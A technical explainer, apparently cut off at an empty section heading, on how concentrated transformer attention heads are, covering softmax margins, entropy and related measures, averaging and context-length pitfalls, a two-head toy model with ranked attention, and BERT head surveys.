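# All-or-nothing attention patterns in transformer heads

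## How does an attention head divide its weight, and how is the division measured?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Its layers update these vectors in sequence, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last token. Most of the arithmetic in a layer handles each token separately, and only the attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of one among the tokens it can attend to and takes a weighted average of their contents.

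Interpretability researchers disagree about how unevenly attention heads usually divide their weight. Some describe heads as all-or-nothing, with nearly all the weight on one token, while others report that most heads spread it out. The disagreement is harder to settle because "all-or-nothing" covers three claims. Single-token dominance is the claim that one token receives nearly all the weight at a typical query position, which is the token for which the head is computing attention. Selection among matches is the claim that a head with several relevant tokens in view puts its weight on the strongest match instead of splitting it among them. On-off switching is the claim that a head either puts its weight on an uninformative token or attends to content, with little in between. A head can satisfy one of these claims and fail another, and some of the usual measurements do not show which ones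 it satisfies.

### From scores to weights

A head turns each token's vector into three shorter ones by multiplying it with three matrices learned in training. The query encodes what the head is to match when it looks from that token. The key is what the head compares with other tokens' queries, and the value is the content the token contributes if it receives weight. To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. For query position $i$ and visible token $j$ the whole calculation is

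$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score, $\alpha_{ij}$ the attention weight and $o_i$ the weighted sum of values. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which studies the 144 heads of an early Google language model, omits the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), which shows that attention is equivalent to a form of associative memory, includes it. The division only sets the units of the scores, but these matter for the numbers below. In a head with 64 dimensions, each score is the raw dot product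 divided by eight, so a score gap of 2.2 corresponds to a dot-product gap of almost 18.

An attention head's weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score at a query position multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the weights don't change. The ratio of any two tokens' weights is $e^{\text{gap}}$, where the gap is the difference between their scores, regardless of what else is in the context. Because the exponential of a finite score is never zero, every visible token gets some weight. Only masking produces weights of exactly zero. In models that generate text, the mask sets the score of every token after the query token to minus infinity, so the head gives weight only to the query token and those before it.

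The weights must also sum to one, so a head has to assign weight even when no token is relevant. In many models, much of that weight goes to the first token, which then serves as an attention sink. Some newer designs loosen the constraint. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), which tests retrieval from very large collections of documents, considers a softmax with a learned constant added to the denominator. The constant acts as an extra slot. When the highest scores fall below it, weight goes to the slot and the weights on real tokens sum to less than one. The measures below all assume a sum of one, so in such a model an analyst has to either treat the slot as one more token or rescale the other weights. For example, a head with 0.6 in the slot and 0.4 on a single word is split if the slot is included, but perfectly concentrated after rescaling.

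### Where to attend and what to copy

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic function of a head as moving information from one token's vector to another's. The head computes a value for each token ($v_j = W_V x_j$), mixes the values according to the attention weights ($r_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$), multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the vector at the query position. The value and output matrices act only as the product $W_O W_V$, and the query and key matrices act only as the product $W_Q^T W_K$. A head can therefore be split into a QK circuit, which determines where it attends, and an OV circuit, which determines what it copies from there.

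They justify treating the circuits separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then again with those weights frozen. In the small attention-only models they study, ignoring normalisation steps, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, so all of the model's nonlinearity is in how it sets its attention weights. Heads in the same layer also work independently, each adding its own output. A layer of twelve heads can therefore attend sharply to twelve different tokens from the same query position, which complicates averaging over heads.

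Every measure of concentration describes only the QK circuit. A weight of 0.9 on a token whose value vector is close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two heads in the model's first layer were about equally concentrated. On the task of predicting $ab + c$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$, disabling one of them had roughly five times the effect of disabling any other head in any layer, while disabling the other had almost no effect. The model is small and the task is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that concentration does not establish importance.

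### Soft retrieval and hard attention

Soft retrieval models attention as a lookup that returns a weighted average of stored items. Hard attention is an idealisation that gives all weight to the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally among exact ties. According to Ramsauer and colleagues, early memory networks fetched the single stored item with the largest dot product, and later ones used a softmax instead because gradient-based training needs a function that changes smoothly.

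Softmax attention also approaches hard attention when all scores are divided by a number called the temperature and that number shrinks towards zero, because the gaps between scores grow without limit. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that tokens tied for the top score share the weight evenly in this limit. Theorists also study a stricter version that breaks ties by position, for example by choosing the leftmost token. The tie rule affects what a transformer can compute. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), transformers that average over ties can determine whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, but transformers that always pick a single token cannot.

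Exact ties are rare in real heads, but near-ties give much the same result. A score gap of 0.1 between two matches splits the weight between them about 52 to 48, and a gap of 1 splits it 73 to 27. So a softmax head can score one match higher than another and still blend the two almost equally.

### How large a margin does a sharp choice need?

Between two contenders, a score gap of 2.2 already gives a 90:10 split, because $e^{2.2}$ is about nine. Now let the top token face $m$ rivals with equal scores, and call its lead over them the margin $g$. Its weight is

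$$\alpha = \frac{e^g}{e^g + m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \ln m$$

For a weight of 0.9 the required margin is $\ln(9m)$.

| Equal rivals | Margin for weight 0.5 | Margin for weight 0.9 | Margin for weight 0.99 | Weight if the margin stays at 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 0.009 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 16.1 | 0.00009 |

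Each time the number of competing tokens grows tenfold, a head needs another 2.3 points of margin to keep the same weight on its target token. The required margin rises slowly because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of competing tokens. But if the margin stays the same, the target loses nearly all its weight, as the last column shows.

Whether a head's attention looks all-or-nothing can depend on which tokens are compared. Suppose a head gives one relevant token a score of 6, a second relevant token 3.8, and each of a thousand irrelevant tokens 0. The first token gets nine times the weight of the second, but only 28% of the total. The second gets 3%, and the irrelevant tokens together get the remaining 69%. An experiment that compares only the two relevant tokens would correctly show sharp selection among matches, while a survey of the whole row of weights would correctly show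 that the head falls far short of single-token dominance.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the same rule for a weight of one half, that the relevant token's score must exceed the average of the others by about $\ln N$, where $N$ is the number of tokens. This understates the lead needed when the other scores vary, because the softmax sums exponentials, so scores above the average add more to the total than scores equally far below it subtract. If the other scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lead over their average must grow by a further $\sigma^2/2$, which is 2 when $\sigma$ is 2.

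Letting several tokens share the weight lowers the required margin only by a constant. If ten tokens may share the 0.9, the margin falls by about 2.3, but it still rises with the logarithm of the context length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives for any fixed number of favoured tokens. A similar requirement appears in associative-memory theory, where Ramsauer and colleagues bound the error in retrieving one of $N$ stored patterns by a quantity proportional to $(N-1)\,e^{-\beta\Delta}$. Here $\Delta$ is the pattern's separation from its nearest competitor and $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. The bound falls exponentially with $\beta\Delta$ but grows with $N-1$, so $\beta\Delta$ has to grow like $\ln(N-1)$ to keep the bound fixed as more patterns are stored. If scores stay within fixed limits while the context grows, no head can keep 0.9 of its weight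 on a fixed number of tokens, as *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves.

### Measuring concentration

The maximum weight is the largest attention weight at one query position. It is the most direct test of whether one token dominates, but it does not measure how the remaining weight is divided among the other tokens.

Entropy takes the whole row into account:

$$H = -\sum_j \alpha_j \ln \alpha_j$$

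The entropy $H$ of a row of attention weights is zero if one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ if $n$ tokens share it equally. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Nats are unfamiliar to most people, so it helps to convert entropy into the effective number of tokens, $e^H$, which is 1 in the first case and $n$ in the second. Clark and colleagues measured an average entropy of 3.89 nats in BERT's last layer for attention from a special token at the start of the text. That corresponds to an even split over about 49 tokens, in segments of at most 128.

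The 90% count is the smallest number of tokens whose weights add up to 0.90. It comes from Ramsauer and colleagues, who computed it across many sequences and took the median for each head. Normalised entropy is $H / \ln n$, where $H$ is the entropy of the weights and $n$ is the number of visible tokens. It is 0 when one token gets all the weight and 1 when the weight is spread evenly.

These measures are interchangeable on extreme rows but can differ on less extreme ones, such as the following three. In row A, one token has weight 0.9 and a hundred others have 0.001 each. In row B, two tokens have 0.5 each. In row C, one token has 0.5 and five hundred others have 0.001 each.

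| Measure | A: 0.9 plus 100 × 0.001 | B: 0.5 plus 0.5 | C: 0.5 plus 500 × 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 3.80 |
| Effective number of tokens | 2.2 | 2.0 | 45 |
| 90% count | 1 | 2 | 401 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

A and B have similar entropy, with B's slightly lower, even though A is close to what people mean by single-token dominance and B splits its weight equally between two tokens. B and C have similar maximum weights, even though C has only one prominent token and spreads the rest of its weight over five hundred others. B has the highest possible normalised entropy because its context contains only two tokens. In a context of 501 tokens, with almost no weight on the other 499, its normalised entropy would drop to 0.11.

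An exact identity explains the confusion between A and B. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, split off one token with weight $s$ and write

$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi)$$

where $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of a two-way split between that token and everything else, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the remaining weights after rescaling them to sum to one. Apply it to the top token. Row A gets 0.33 nats from the split between favourite and rest, and 0.46 nats from the way the last tenth of the weight scatters over a hundred tokens. Row B gets all of its 0.69 nats from the split. Two quite different quantities have ended up in one sum. Papamichalis and Ruane recommend reporting $s$ and $H(\pi)$ as a pair. They have the attention sink in mind, and for that token the choice is not academic: *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports an average entropy of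 1.21 nats for LLaMA-8B, a language model from Meta, with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

An attention row with entropy below about 0.325 nats must give one token more than 0.9 of its weight. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026), which computes entropy separately at every query position, plots some heads that stay below about 0.00001 nats throughout, so less than a millionth of the weight at each position falls outside the top token. The guaranteed top weight falls gradually as entropy rises, but at 0.5 nats it is still about 0.80. The top two tokens can have nearly equal weights only once entropy nears 0.69 nats, the entropy of an even two-way split. At that level, we cannot distinguish a near-even split from one dominant token followed by many small weights using entropy alone, as rows A and B show.

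The 90% count has its own weakness, which is that a small change in weight near the threshold can change the count a lot. If the top weight in row A falls from 0.90 to 0.89 and the difference is spread over ten more tokens at 0.001 each, the entropy rises from 0.79 to 0.86, but the count jumps from 1 to 11. Ramsauer and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting heads into four broad classes, according to whether the median count exceeds a half, an eighth or a thirty-second of the tokens in the sequence. In a sequence of 512 tokens, the most focused class includes every head with a median count of up to 16, so being in that class does not show that a head picks one token.

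Some researchers add up the squares of the weights instead. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025), which compares variants of the attention mechanism, reports the square root of that sum over a head's entire attention matrix, along with its entropy. For single rows, the sum of squares is 0.81 in A, 0.50 in B and 0.25 in C, so it distinguishes the three. But almost all of the sum comes from the large weights. In C, the five hundred tokens with small weights hold half the total weight but add only 0.0005 to the sum.

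None of these numbers depends on where the attended tokens are. A head can attend only to tokens within a few positions of the query and still spread its weight evenly among them, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) measures distance and entropy separately in vision models.

### What averaging does to the numbers

A head produces a separate row of weights at every query position of every prompt, so describing the head with one number requires averaging. Averaging the weights before computing the entropy can give the opposite result from computing each row's entropy and then averaging. For example, a head that always gives weight 1 to the previous token has zero entropy at each query position, so its average entropy is also zero. If its weights are first averaged over a hundred query positions, each of a hundred tokens gets 0.01, the entropy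 is 4.6 nats and the effective number of tokens is 100. The head then appears to spread its weight evenly, even though it never splits it.

Gupta and colleagues warn about a version of this error. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies, and pooling the weights first systematically overstates the spread. They compute entropy at each query position in each sample and average last. (The gap between the two figures is useful in its own right. It equals the mutual information between query position and attended position, which is to say how far the head's target depends on where it is looking from. For a head fixed on the first token the gap is zero; for the previous-token head it is as large as it can be.)

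Pooling over prompts blurs the pattern in the same way, since the token that matters sits in a different place in each prompt, and so does pooling over heads. If 32 heads each give all their weight to a different token, the pooled row has an entropy of 3.5 nats even though no head splits its weight. Pooling over heads is common. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, average the weights of all heads in a layer before taking the entropy, and use the result to sort the tokens of a reasoning trace by the training signal they supply. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) also averages over all heads by default, and uses the result to pick layers. The pooled figure may work well for these purposes, but it is not evidence of how a single head divides its weight, and reading it that way tends to make heads look more diffuse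 than they are.

Papamichalis and Ruane summarise each head by a geometric average. They multiply the weights a token receives across n rows, take the nth root, and rescale the results to sum to one. Compared with an ordinary average, this raises the share of tokens that receive steady weight and lowers the share of those that receive weight only occasionally. Suppose a head gives the first token 0.5 at each of two query positions, while a second token receives 0.49 and then 0.01, and a third receives 0.01 and then 0.49. The first token's share is 0.5 with the ordinary average and 0.78 with the geometric one. In Pythia-70M, a small open research model, they measured the first token's average share as 0.08 with ordinary averaging and 0.43 with geometric averaging. Two papers can therefore correctly report very different concentration for the same model if they use different averages.

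Computing entropy at each query position before averaging avoids the overestimate but still hides variation. A head with an entropy of 0 nats at half its query positions and 6 at the other half has a mean of 3, a value it never takes. Average weights can hide variation in the same way. Clark and colleagues found four BERT heads that, on average, put more than half of their weight on the previous token. A head could reach that average by giving the previous token slightly more than half of its weight at every position, or by giving it all of its weight at slightly more than half of the positions and none at the others. Only the second pattern would be evidence of on-off switching, so testing for it requires knowing how the values are distributed across query positions, not just their mean.

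### Context length changes every measure

All of these figures depend on how many tokens are visible, and short test sentences make heads look sharper than they are. With $n$ tokens visible, the maximum weight is at least $1/n$. At the first query position of a text generator, only one token is visible, so every head has a maximum weight of 1. At the second, the maximum weight cannot fall below 0.5. A head that always spreads its weight evenly averages a maximum weight of 0.29 over a ten-token prompt and 0.007 over a thousand-token prompt.

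Raw entropy can be at most $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens, which is 4.6 nats for a hundred tokens and 11.5 for a hundred thousand. It can rise as the context gets longer even if the top token's share does not change. If the five hundred background tokens in row C, each with weight 0.001, are replaced by five thousand with weight 0.0001, the maximum weight is still 0.5. But the effective number of tokens rises from 45 to 141, and the 90% count, the most sensitive of these measures, rises from 401 to 4,001.

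Normalised entropy is the standard way to correct for the mechanical growth of entropy with visible context. Li and colleagues adopt it for this reason, and Gupta and colleagues need it to compare a dataset with 4 attended items against one with 35. But it introduces the opposite distortion, because it falls as the context grows even when the head still divides its weight in the same way. A head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens has a normalised entropy of 1 when those are the only tokens in view, 0.15 among a hundred and 0.06 among a hundred thousand. The TabPFN figures show the effect at small scale. One head has a normalised entropy of 0.22 on both datasets, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.4 tokens where there are 4 and about 2.2 where there are 35.

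The same caution applies when the number of tokens needed to reach 90% of the weight is expressed as a fraction of the sequence. A head that needs 16 tokens to reach 0.90 falls into Ramsauer and colleagues' most focused class at 512 tokens, but into the next, less focused class at 256. Comparing heads across models or papers is therefore safe only at matched context lengths, or when the raw maximum weight and the number of visible tokens are also reported.

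## Where does the claim that heads are all-or-nothing come from?

The plainest statement of the claim is in *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* (Greenspan and Wynroe, 2023), which studies a model small enough to read by hand. They trained a one-layer transformer with two heads on an artificial task and found that each head put its weight on one relevant token at a time. They called this an "all or nothing" approach to attention and added, in a single sentence, that heads in real models seem to behave the same way. They gave no data for this, and neither did the people who later said the opposite. But Greenspan and Wynroe's analysis of the toy model is detailed enough to check how much of its behaviour requires all-or-nothing attention.

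### Tokens compete for weight

The background to this claim is an argument about what a single layer of attention can compute. Elhage and colleagues described a transformer with only one layer of attention heads as a collection of bigrams, which predict the next token from the current one, and skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram has the form [A]…[B] → [C], meaning that if A appeared earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more likely. If this description were complete, each earlier token would change the prediction by a fixed amount, whatever else was in the context.

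Adding up separate contributions from earlier letters isn't always enough to predict the next one. Consider a language with four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, where the model has to predict the fourth letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because each of A, B, C and D appears in one string ending in T and one ending in F, and Q appears in all four. Let $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ be the contributions of A, B, C and D towards predicting T rather than F. Then $a+c$ and $b+d$ must be positive, while $a+d$ and $b+c$ must be negative. But both pairs of sums add up to $a+b+c+d$, which can't be both positive and negative.

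Two attention heads can solve the task. Both attend from Q, give Q itself a very low score, and treat the other letters as follows.

| Letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | nothing | very high | nothing |
| B | very high | nothing | very low | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |

For ACQ, head 1 gives nearly all its weight to C and writes T, while head 2 gives nearly all its weight to A and writes nothing. For BCQ, head 1 gives nearly all its weight to B, and head 2 writes F. Because each head's weights sum to one, any weight head 1 gives to B reduces the weight left for the other letters, which keeps it from writing what it would otherwise have written about C. One of Elhage's co-authors accepted the example and described it as competition between skip-trigrams, comparing it to a protein that binds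 so strongly that it blocks another from binding.

Competition is a weaker property than all-or-nothing attention, though. Suppose head 1 gave B and C the same score. On BCQ it would then split its weight evenly and write T at half strength, but head 2 would still write F at full strength, and F would win. So the example shows that a head can make one token's effect depend on whether another is present, but not that the weights must be near 0 or 1.

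### Anthropic's skip-trigram models

Greenspan and Wynroe were responding to a toy model about superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of preliminary notes, Anthropic's interpretability team suggested that something similar might happen with attention heads. The team trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance.

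The team chose skip-trigrams that are hard for a single head to implement together. They all began with the same token but required different predictions, as in [0]…[1] → [4] and [0]…[2] → [5]. When a head attends to [0], its OV circuit has access only to [0] and not to the token the head is attending from, so it can't write 4 in one case and 5 in the other. The team called such skip-trigrams OV-incoherent. When there were more of them than heads, the trained models spread each one over at least two heads.

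The team did not understand the algorithm at the time. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained a simpler model and found that two heads are enough for a large number of these skip-trigrams. The first head attends from the current token to itself and predicts as if [0] were present, so from [1] it predicts 4. If [0] is in the context, the second head attends to it and writes nothing, so the prediction of 4 remains. Otherwise, it attends to the current token and cancels the prediction by writing the exact negative of the first head's output.

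In the idealised algorithm, the second head switches cleanly on and off, attending either to a token from which it copies nothing or to content. But Anthropic reported that trained models did not divide the two jobs neatly between heads, and that each head handled a subset of the skip-trigrams. The team was also no longer certain that "superposition" was the right word for what they had found.

### The two-signal task

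Greenspan and Wynroe studied the reverse problem, in which the model always predicts from the same token but the right answer depends on two earlier tokens together. What a head should copy from one of those tokens therefore depends on the other. They called this the OV-coherent case.

The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. In noise sequences, the context and the answer are random draws from 5 to 11, so there is nothing to learn. In signal sequences, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. Repeats are allowed, so there are ten unordered pairs of these signal tokens, each with its own arbitrary answer. For example, the answer might be 3 for a sequence with 1 and 4, and 7 for a sequence with 3 twice.

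The example model has two heads, token vectors of length 11 ($d_{model}$), and queries, keys and values of length 5 ($d_{head}$). It solves the task with perfect accuracy. Each head learned a strict ranking of the four signal tokens. Head 0 attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, otherwise to 4, and to 1 only if the other three are absent. Head 1 has the reverse ranking (1, 4, 3, 2).

The two heads rank the tokens in opposite orders, so in any pair of signal tokens, each head attends to a different one. If both heads had learned the same ranking, both would have attended to 2 whenever it was present, and neither would have attended to the other token.

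Each head then raises the scores of the answers that fit what it attends to. In idealised form, the pairs whose answers each head supports are these:

| Token attended to | Head 0 (ranking 2, 3, 4, 1) | Head 1 (ranking 1, 4, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1+1 | 1+1, 1+2, 1+3, 1+4 |
| 2 | 1+2, 2+2, 2+3, 2+4 | 2+2 |
| 3 | 1+3, 3+3, 3+4 | 2+3, 3+3 |
| 4 | 1+4, 4+4 | 2+4, 3+4, 4+4 |

In a sequence that contains 3 and 4 and ends in 0, head 0 ranks 3 above 4, so it attends to 3 and supports the answers for 1+3, 3+3 and 3+4. Head 1 ranks 4 above 3, so it attends to 4 and supports 2+4, 3+4 and 4+4. Only 3+4 gets support from both. The same holds for every pair, because a pair that both heads support must contain the token each head attends to, and must be a double if they attend to the same token.

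### Inference by elimination

The lists in the table get shorter further down each ranking. When head 0 attends to 2, its top-ranked token, the other signal token could be anything, so the head supports all four pairs that contain 2. When it attends to 3, the context can't contain a 2, because the head would have attended to that instead, so the list leaves out 2+3. When it attends to 1, its lowest-ranked token, the context can't contain 2, 3 or 4, so both signal tokens must be 1.

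This is inference by elimination, because a head's attention to one token carries information about tokens to which it gave no weight. Greenspan and Wynroe suggest that a head can in this sense copy information from several tokens while attending to only one. The information is built into the OV circuit, which training has fitted to the QK circuit's ranking, and doesn't travel through the attention weights when the head copies. An analyst who looked only at head 0's output for token 3 would see support for 1+3, 3+3 and 3+4 but couldn't explain why 2+3 is missing. The second head in Anthropic's July model works the same way, since it attends to the current token only when [0] is absent.

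Elimination lets a head convey more than the identity of the attended token, but usually not enough to determine the answer, so the second head has to supply the remaining information. If the four signal tokens are equally likely, so are their sixteen ordered combinations. A single head that gave all its weight to its highest-scoring token could produce only one best guess for each of the four tokens it might attend to, and those guesses would be right in 7 of the 16 cases, or 44%.

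In an idealised version of the algorithm, each head needs only a clear preference for one token, not near-total weight on it. Suppose each head adds one unit of support to every answer on its list, scaled by the attention weight on the token in question, and gives its preferred token a share $\alpha$ and the other signal token $1-\alpha$. For the sequence with 3 and 4, the correct answer gets $2\alpha$. The closest alternatives are the doubles, 3+3 and 4+4, which each get $\alpha$ from one head and $1-\alpha$ from the other, a total of 1. The correct answer scores highest whenever $\alpha$ is above one half. A score gap of only 1 splits the attention 73 to 27, which gives the correct answer 1.46 against 1 for each double. All-or-nothing attention would raise the 1.46 to 2.

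A strict ranking also requires widely spaced attention scores. For each signal token to get nine times the weight of the next one down, their scores must differ by 2.2, so the top and bottom scores of four tokens differ by 6.6. Even the bottom token has to score well above the irrelevant ones. This is easy to arrange for four known tokens but much harder for a head in a language model, where there may be thousands of candidates.

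### Exceptions and criticism

Greenspan and Wynroe report that reversed rankings were by far the most common solution, but some models learned what they call split attention, in which the heads attended to the same tokens to varying degrees. They saw this only when $d_{head}$ was below 3, and took it as a sign that such heads are too small to store the signal tokens separately. They also noted that they had not searched exhaustively for other solutions.

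They also found that one head can solve the whole task once $d_{head}$ is at least 4. This is the more serious exception to a general claim about attention. The count of sixteen cases shows that one head can't be right every time if it gives all its weight to a single token, so a perfect one-head model must divide its weight among tokens.

A reader commenting under the post worked out how it could. The head attends equally to every signal token, and for each one it writes a score of 2 for every pair that contains the token once and 3 for the double, which contains it twice. With 3 and 4 in the context, the scores add up to 4 for 3+4, 3 for each of the two doubles and 2 for the other pairs that contain one of them. With 3 twice, the double gets 6 and the other pairs containing 3 get 4. Each attention weight is one half, which halves all these scores but doesn't change their order. The value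 for the double has to lie between 2 and 4. At 2, the double would tie with the other pairs containing 3 when 3 appears twice, and at 4 it would tie with the correct answer whenever the tokens differ. The head needs at least four dimensions to keep four tokens apart in this way, which matches the threshold the authors found.

The commenter concluded that the heads share a job that one of them could do alone, perhaps so that their errors cancel out. The commenter also concluded that this isn't superposition in the usual sense, which requires more features than the model has dimensions. Spreading one feature over several components is a different and easier problem.

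One of the authors later agreed with much of this. He had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything, conceded that the post was confused about superposition, and wrote that he was a lot less impressed by the work in retrospect. He maintained, however, that models with two heads and enough dimensions still settled on ranked attention even though the simpler method was available. He also argued that two heads with $d_{head} = 1$ could solve the task perfectly, in his view by relying on the same kind of ranking.

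The first of those points is the most interesting evidence from the toy model, because training produced ranked attention even though the heads were not forced to use it. But the task had four relevant tokens, at most two of them present at once, and a separate answer for each pair. A task in which the right output is an average over many tokens would reward blending, and the experiment provides no evidence about how often language models face each kind of task.

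### From the toy model to real heads

Greenspan and Wynroe write that all-or-nothing attention "seems to be a common property of attention patterns in real-model heads." They began by studying heads in a real model that copy a person's name to the end of a sentence, then turned to a toy task when the real one proved awkward to analyse. Their other remarks on language models are more cautious. They call it plausible that real models spread important tokens across pairs of heads with reversed rankings, "albeit much less crisply", and list the search for such pairs as future work.

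Anthropic's next toy model can't be evidence that attention patterns in trained language models are sparse either, because the experiment assumes sparse patterns. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), which mentions Greenspan and Wynroe's post, the team randomly generated five sparse attention patterns and trained a model to compress them into two heads, to see how it would combine them.

In January 2025, Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, asked whether the rows of attention weights in large language models are typically close to one-hot, meaning a weight of 1 on one token and 0 on all the others. She thought the answer would matter for theories of how models compute in superposition. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that they are not, because as far as he remembered, the maximum weight of most heads is well below 90%. He added that it should be very easy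 to get someone to make a graph. His reply is an experienced researcher's recollection, so it is no better as evidence than the sentence it contradicts, but unlike that sentence it can be checked, because it includes a specific quantity and threshold.

A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), takes the same view. It describes attention patterns as "usually diffuse", which it explains as every token attending to every other token. Taken literally, that is true of any softmax head, since no visible token's weight is exactly zero. Even a head with 0.9999 of its weight on one token would count as diffuse.

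The work they cite in that passage explains the choice of words. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrain models so that most connections between tokens are exactly zero, and measure success by counting the connections that remain. A tiny weight and a large one count the same, since both let information through. They show one example of visibly spread-out attention, in a four-layer model with one head per layer that adds two-digit numbers. But this is another toy model, and it shows only that training can produce diffuse heads as well as selective ones.

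### Three claims under one name

These statements contradict each other less than they appear to. Shlegeris's answer is about whether a single token dominates a head's attention, while Greenspan and Wynroe's sentence is about how a head selects among matching tokens. They wrote that heads don't generally spread attention over several "interesting" tokens, and admitted that "interesting" was still poorly defined. Their claim leaves open how much attention goes to the rest of the context.

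Both could be true of the same head. Suppose relevant tokens are present at one query position in twenty, and there the head puts a weight of 0.95 on one of them. At the other nineteen positions, no relevant tokens are present, and it spreads its weight evenly over ten tokens. Its average maximum weight is about 0.14, far below Shlegeris's threshold, even though it selects sharply whenever relevant tokens are present. The toy task has the same structure, since noise sequences contain no signal token for the heads to rank and training does not push them to favour one token over another.

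Neither side of this exchange claimed on-off switching for real heads, although the phrase "all-or-nothing" suggests it more strongly than it does the other two claims. The heads discussed so far, and two simple ones added for comparison, differ in which of the three claims are true of them, as follows.

| Head | Single-token dominance | Selection among matches | On-off switching |
|---|---|---|---|
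| Toy head with a ranking, on signal sequences | Yes, unless the signal token is repeated | Yes | No, it always attends to content |
| Second head in Anthropic's July model | Yes | Never has several matches | Yes |
| Head that always attends to the previous token | Yes | Never has several matches | No |
| Single head that attends equally to both signal tokens | No | No | No |
| Head that rests on the first token and splits evenly over any matches | Only while resting | No | Yes |

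The exception in the first row matters for measurement. If a signal token appears twice and the model has no information about position, the two copies have identical scores, so neither can get more than half the weight. The head is still following its ranking and copies the same content from both places, but this would be counted as a failure of concentration in a survey of maximum weights. Names and common words recur often in ordinary text, so such ties and near-ties could be frequent.

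The claims also need different evidence. Researchers can test single-token dominance by measuring a head's maximum attention weights on ordinary text, and on-off switching by measuring how those maximums are distributed across query positions. Testing selection among matches requires inputs with at least two relevant tokens. It also requires a definition of "relevant" that doesn't depend on where the head attends, because otherwise the claim is true by construction.

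## How concentrated are heads across whole models?

Linda Linsefors's question was about typical heads, so answering it requires measuring every head in a model on ordinary text. Researchers have published such surveys since 2019, first of BERT, which attends both forwards and backwards, and more recently of decoder models, which generate text and attend only backwards. None reports the maximum weight at each query position for every head, which would settle the question. But several report quantities that limit the maximum weight, and these rule out some versions of the claim.

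### BERT's broad and narrow heads

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens and computed the average entropy of each of its 144 heads. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, attend very broadly and typically give no word more than 10% of their weight. Their output is roughly an average of all the words in the passage.

If no token gets more than 0.10 of the weight, at least ten tokens share it. The entropy is then at least $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, and the effective number of tokens is at least 10. No single token dominates in these heads, but they may still weight some tokens more than others. An even split over 128 tokens gives each one 0.008, so a token with a weight of 0.10 gets about 13 times its even share.

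At the other end, nine of the 144 heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on a neighbouring token. Four are the previous-token heads mentioned earlier, and the other five attend to the next token. Four of the nine are in the first two layers, so the lower layers contain both the broadest heads in the model and several that put most of their weight on one token, a mix that an average over a whole layer would hide.

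Elena Voita and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models with a measure closer to single-token dominance. They defined a head's confidence as its maximum attention weight averaged over the tokens of many sentences, leaving out the end-of-sentence token. Heads with high confidence also tended to matter more to the model's output, by a separate estimate of importance. The clearest exception was in the first layer, where the most important head had low confidence. Because confidence is an average, it cannot distinguish a head that is always moderately focused from one that alternates between sharply focused and diffuse attention.

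### What the four BERT classes allow

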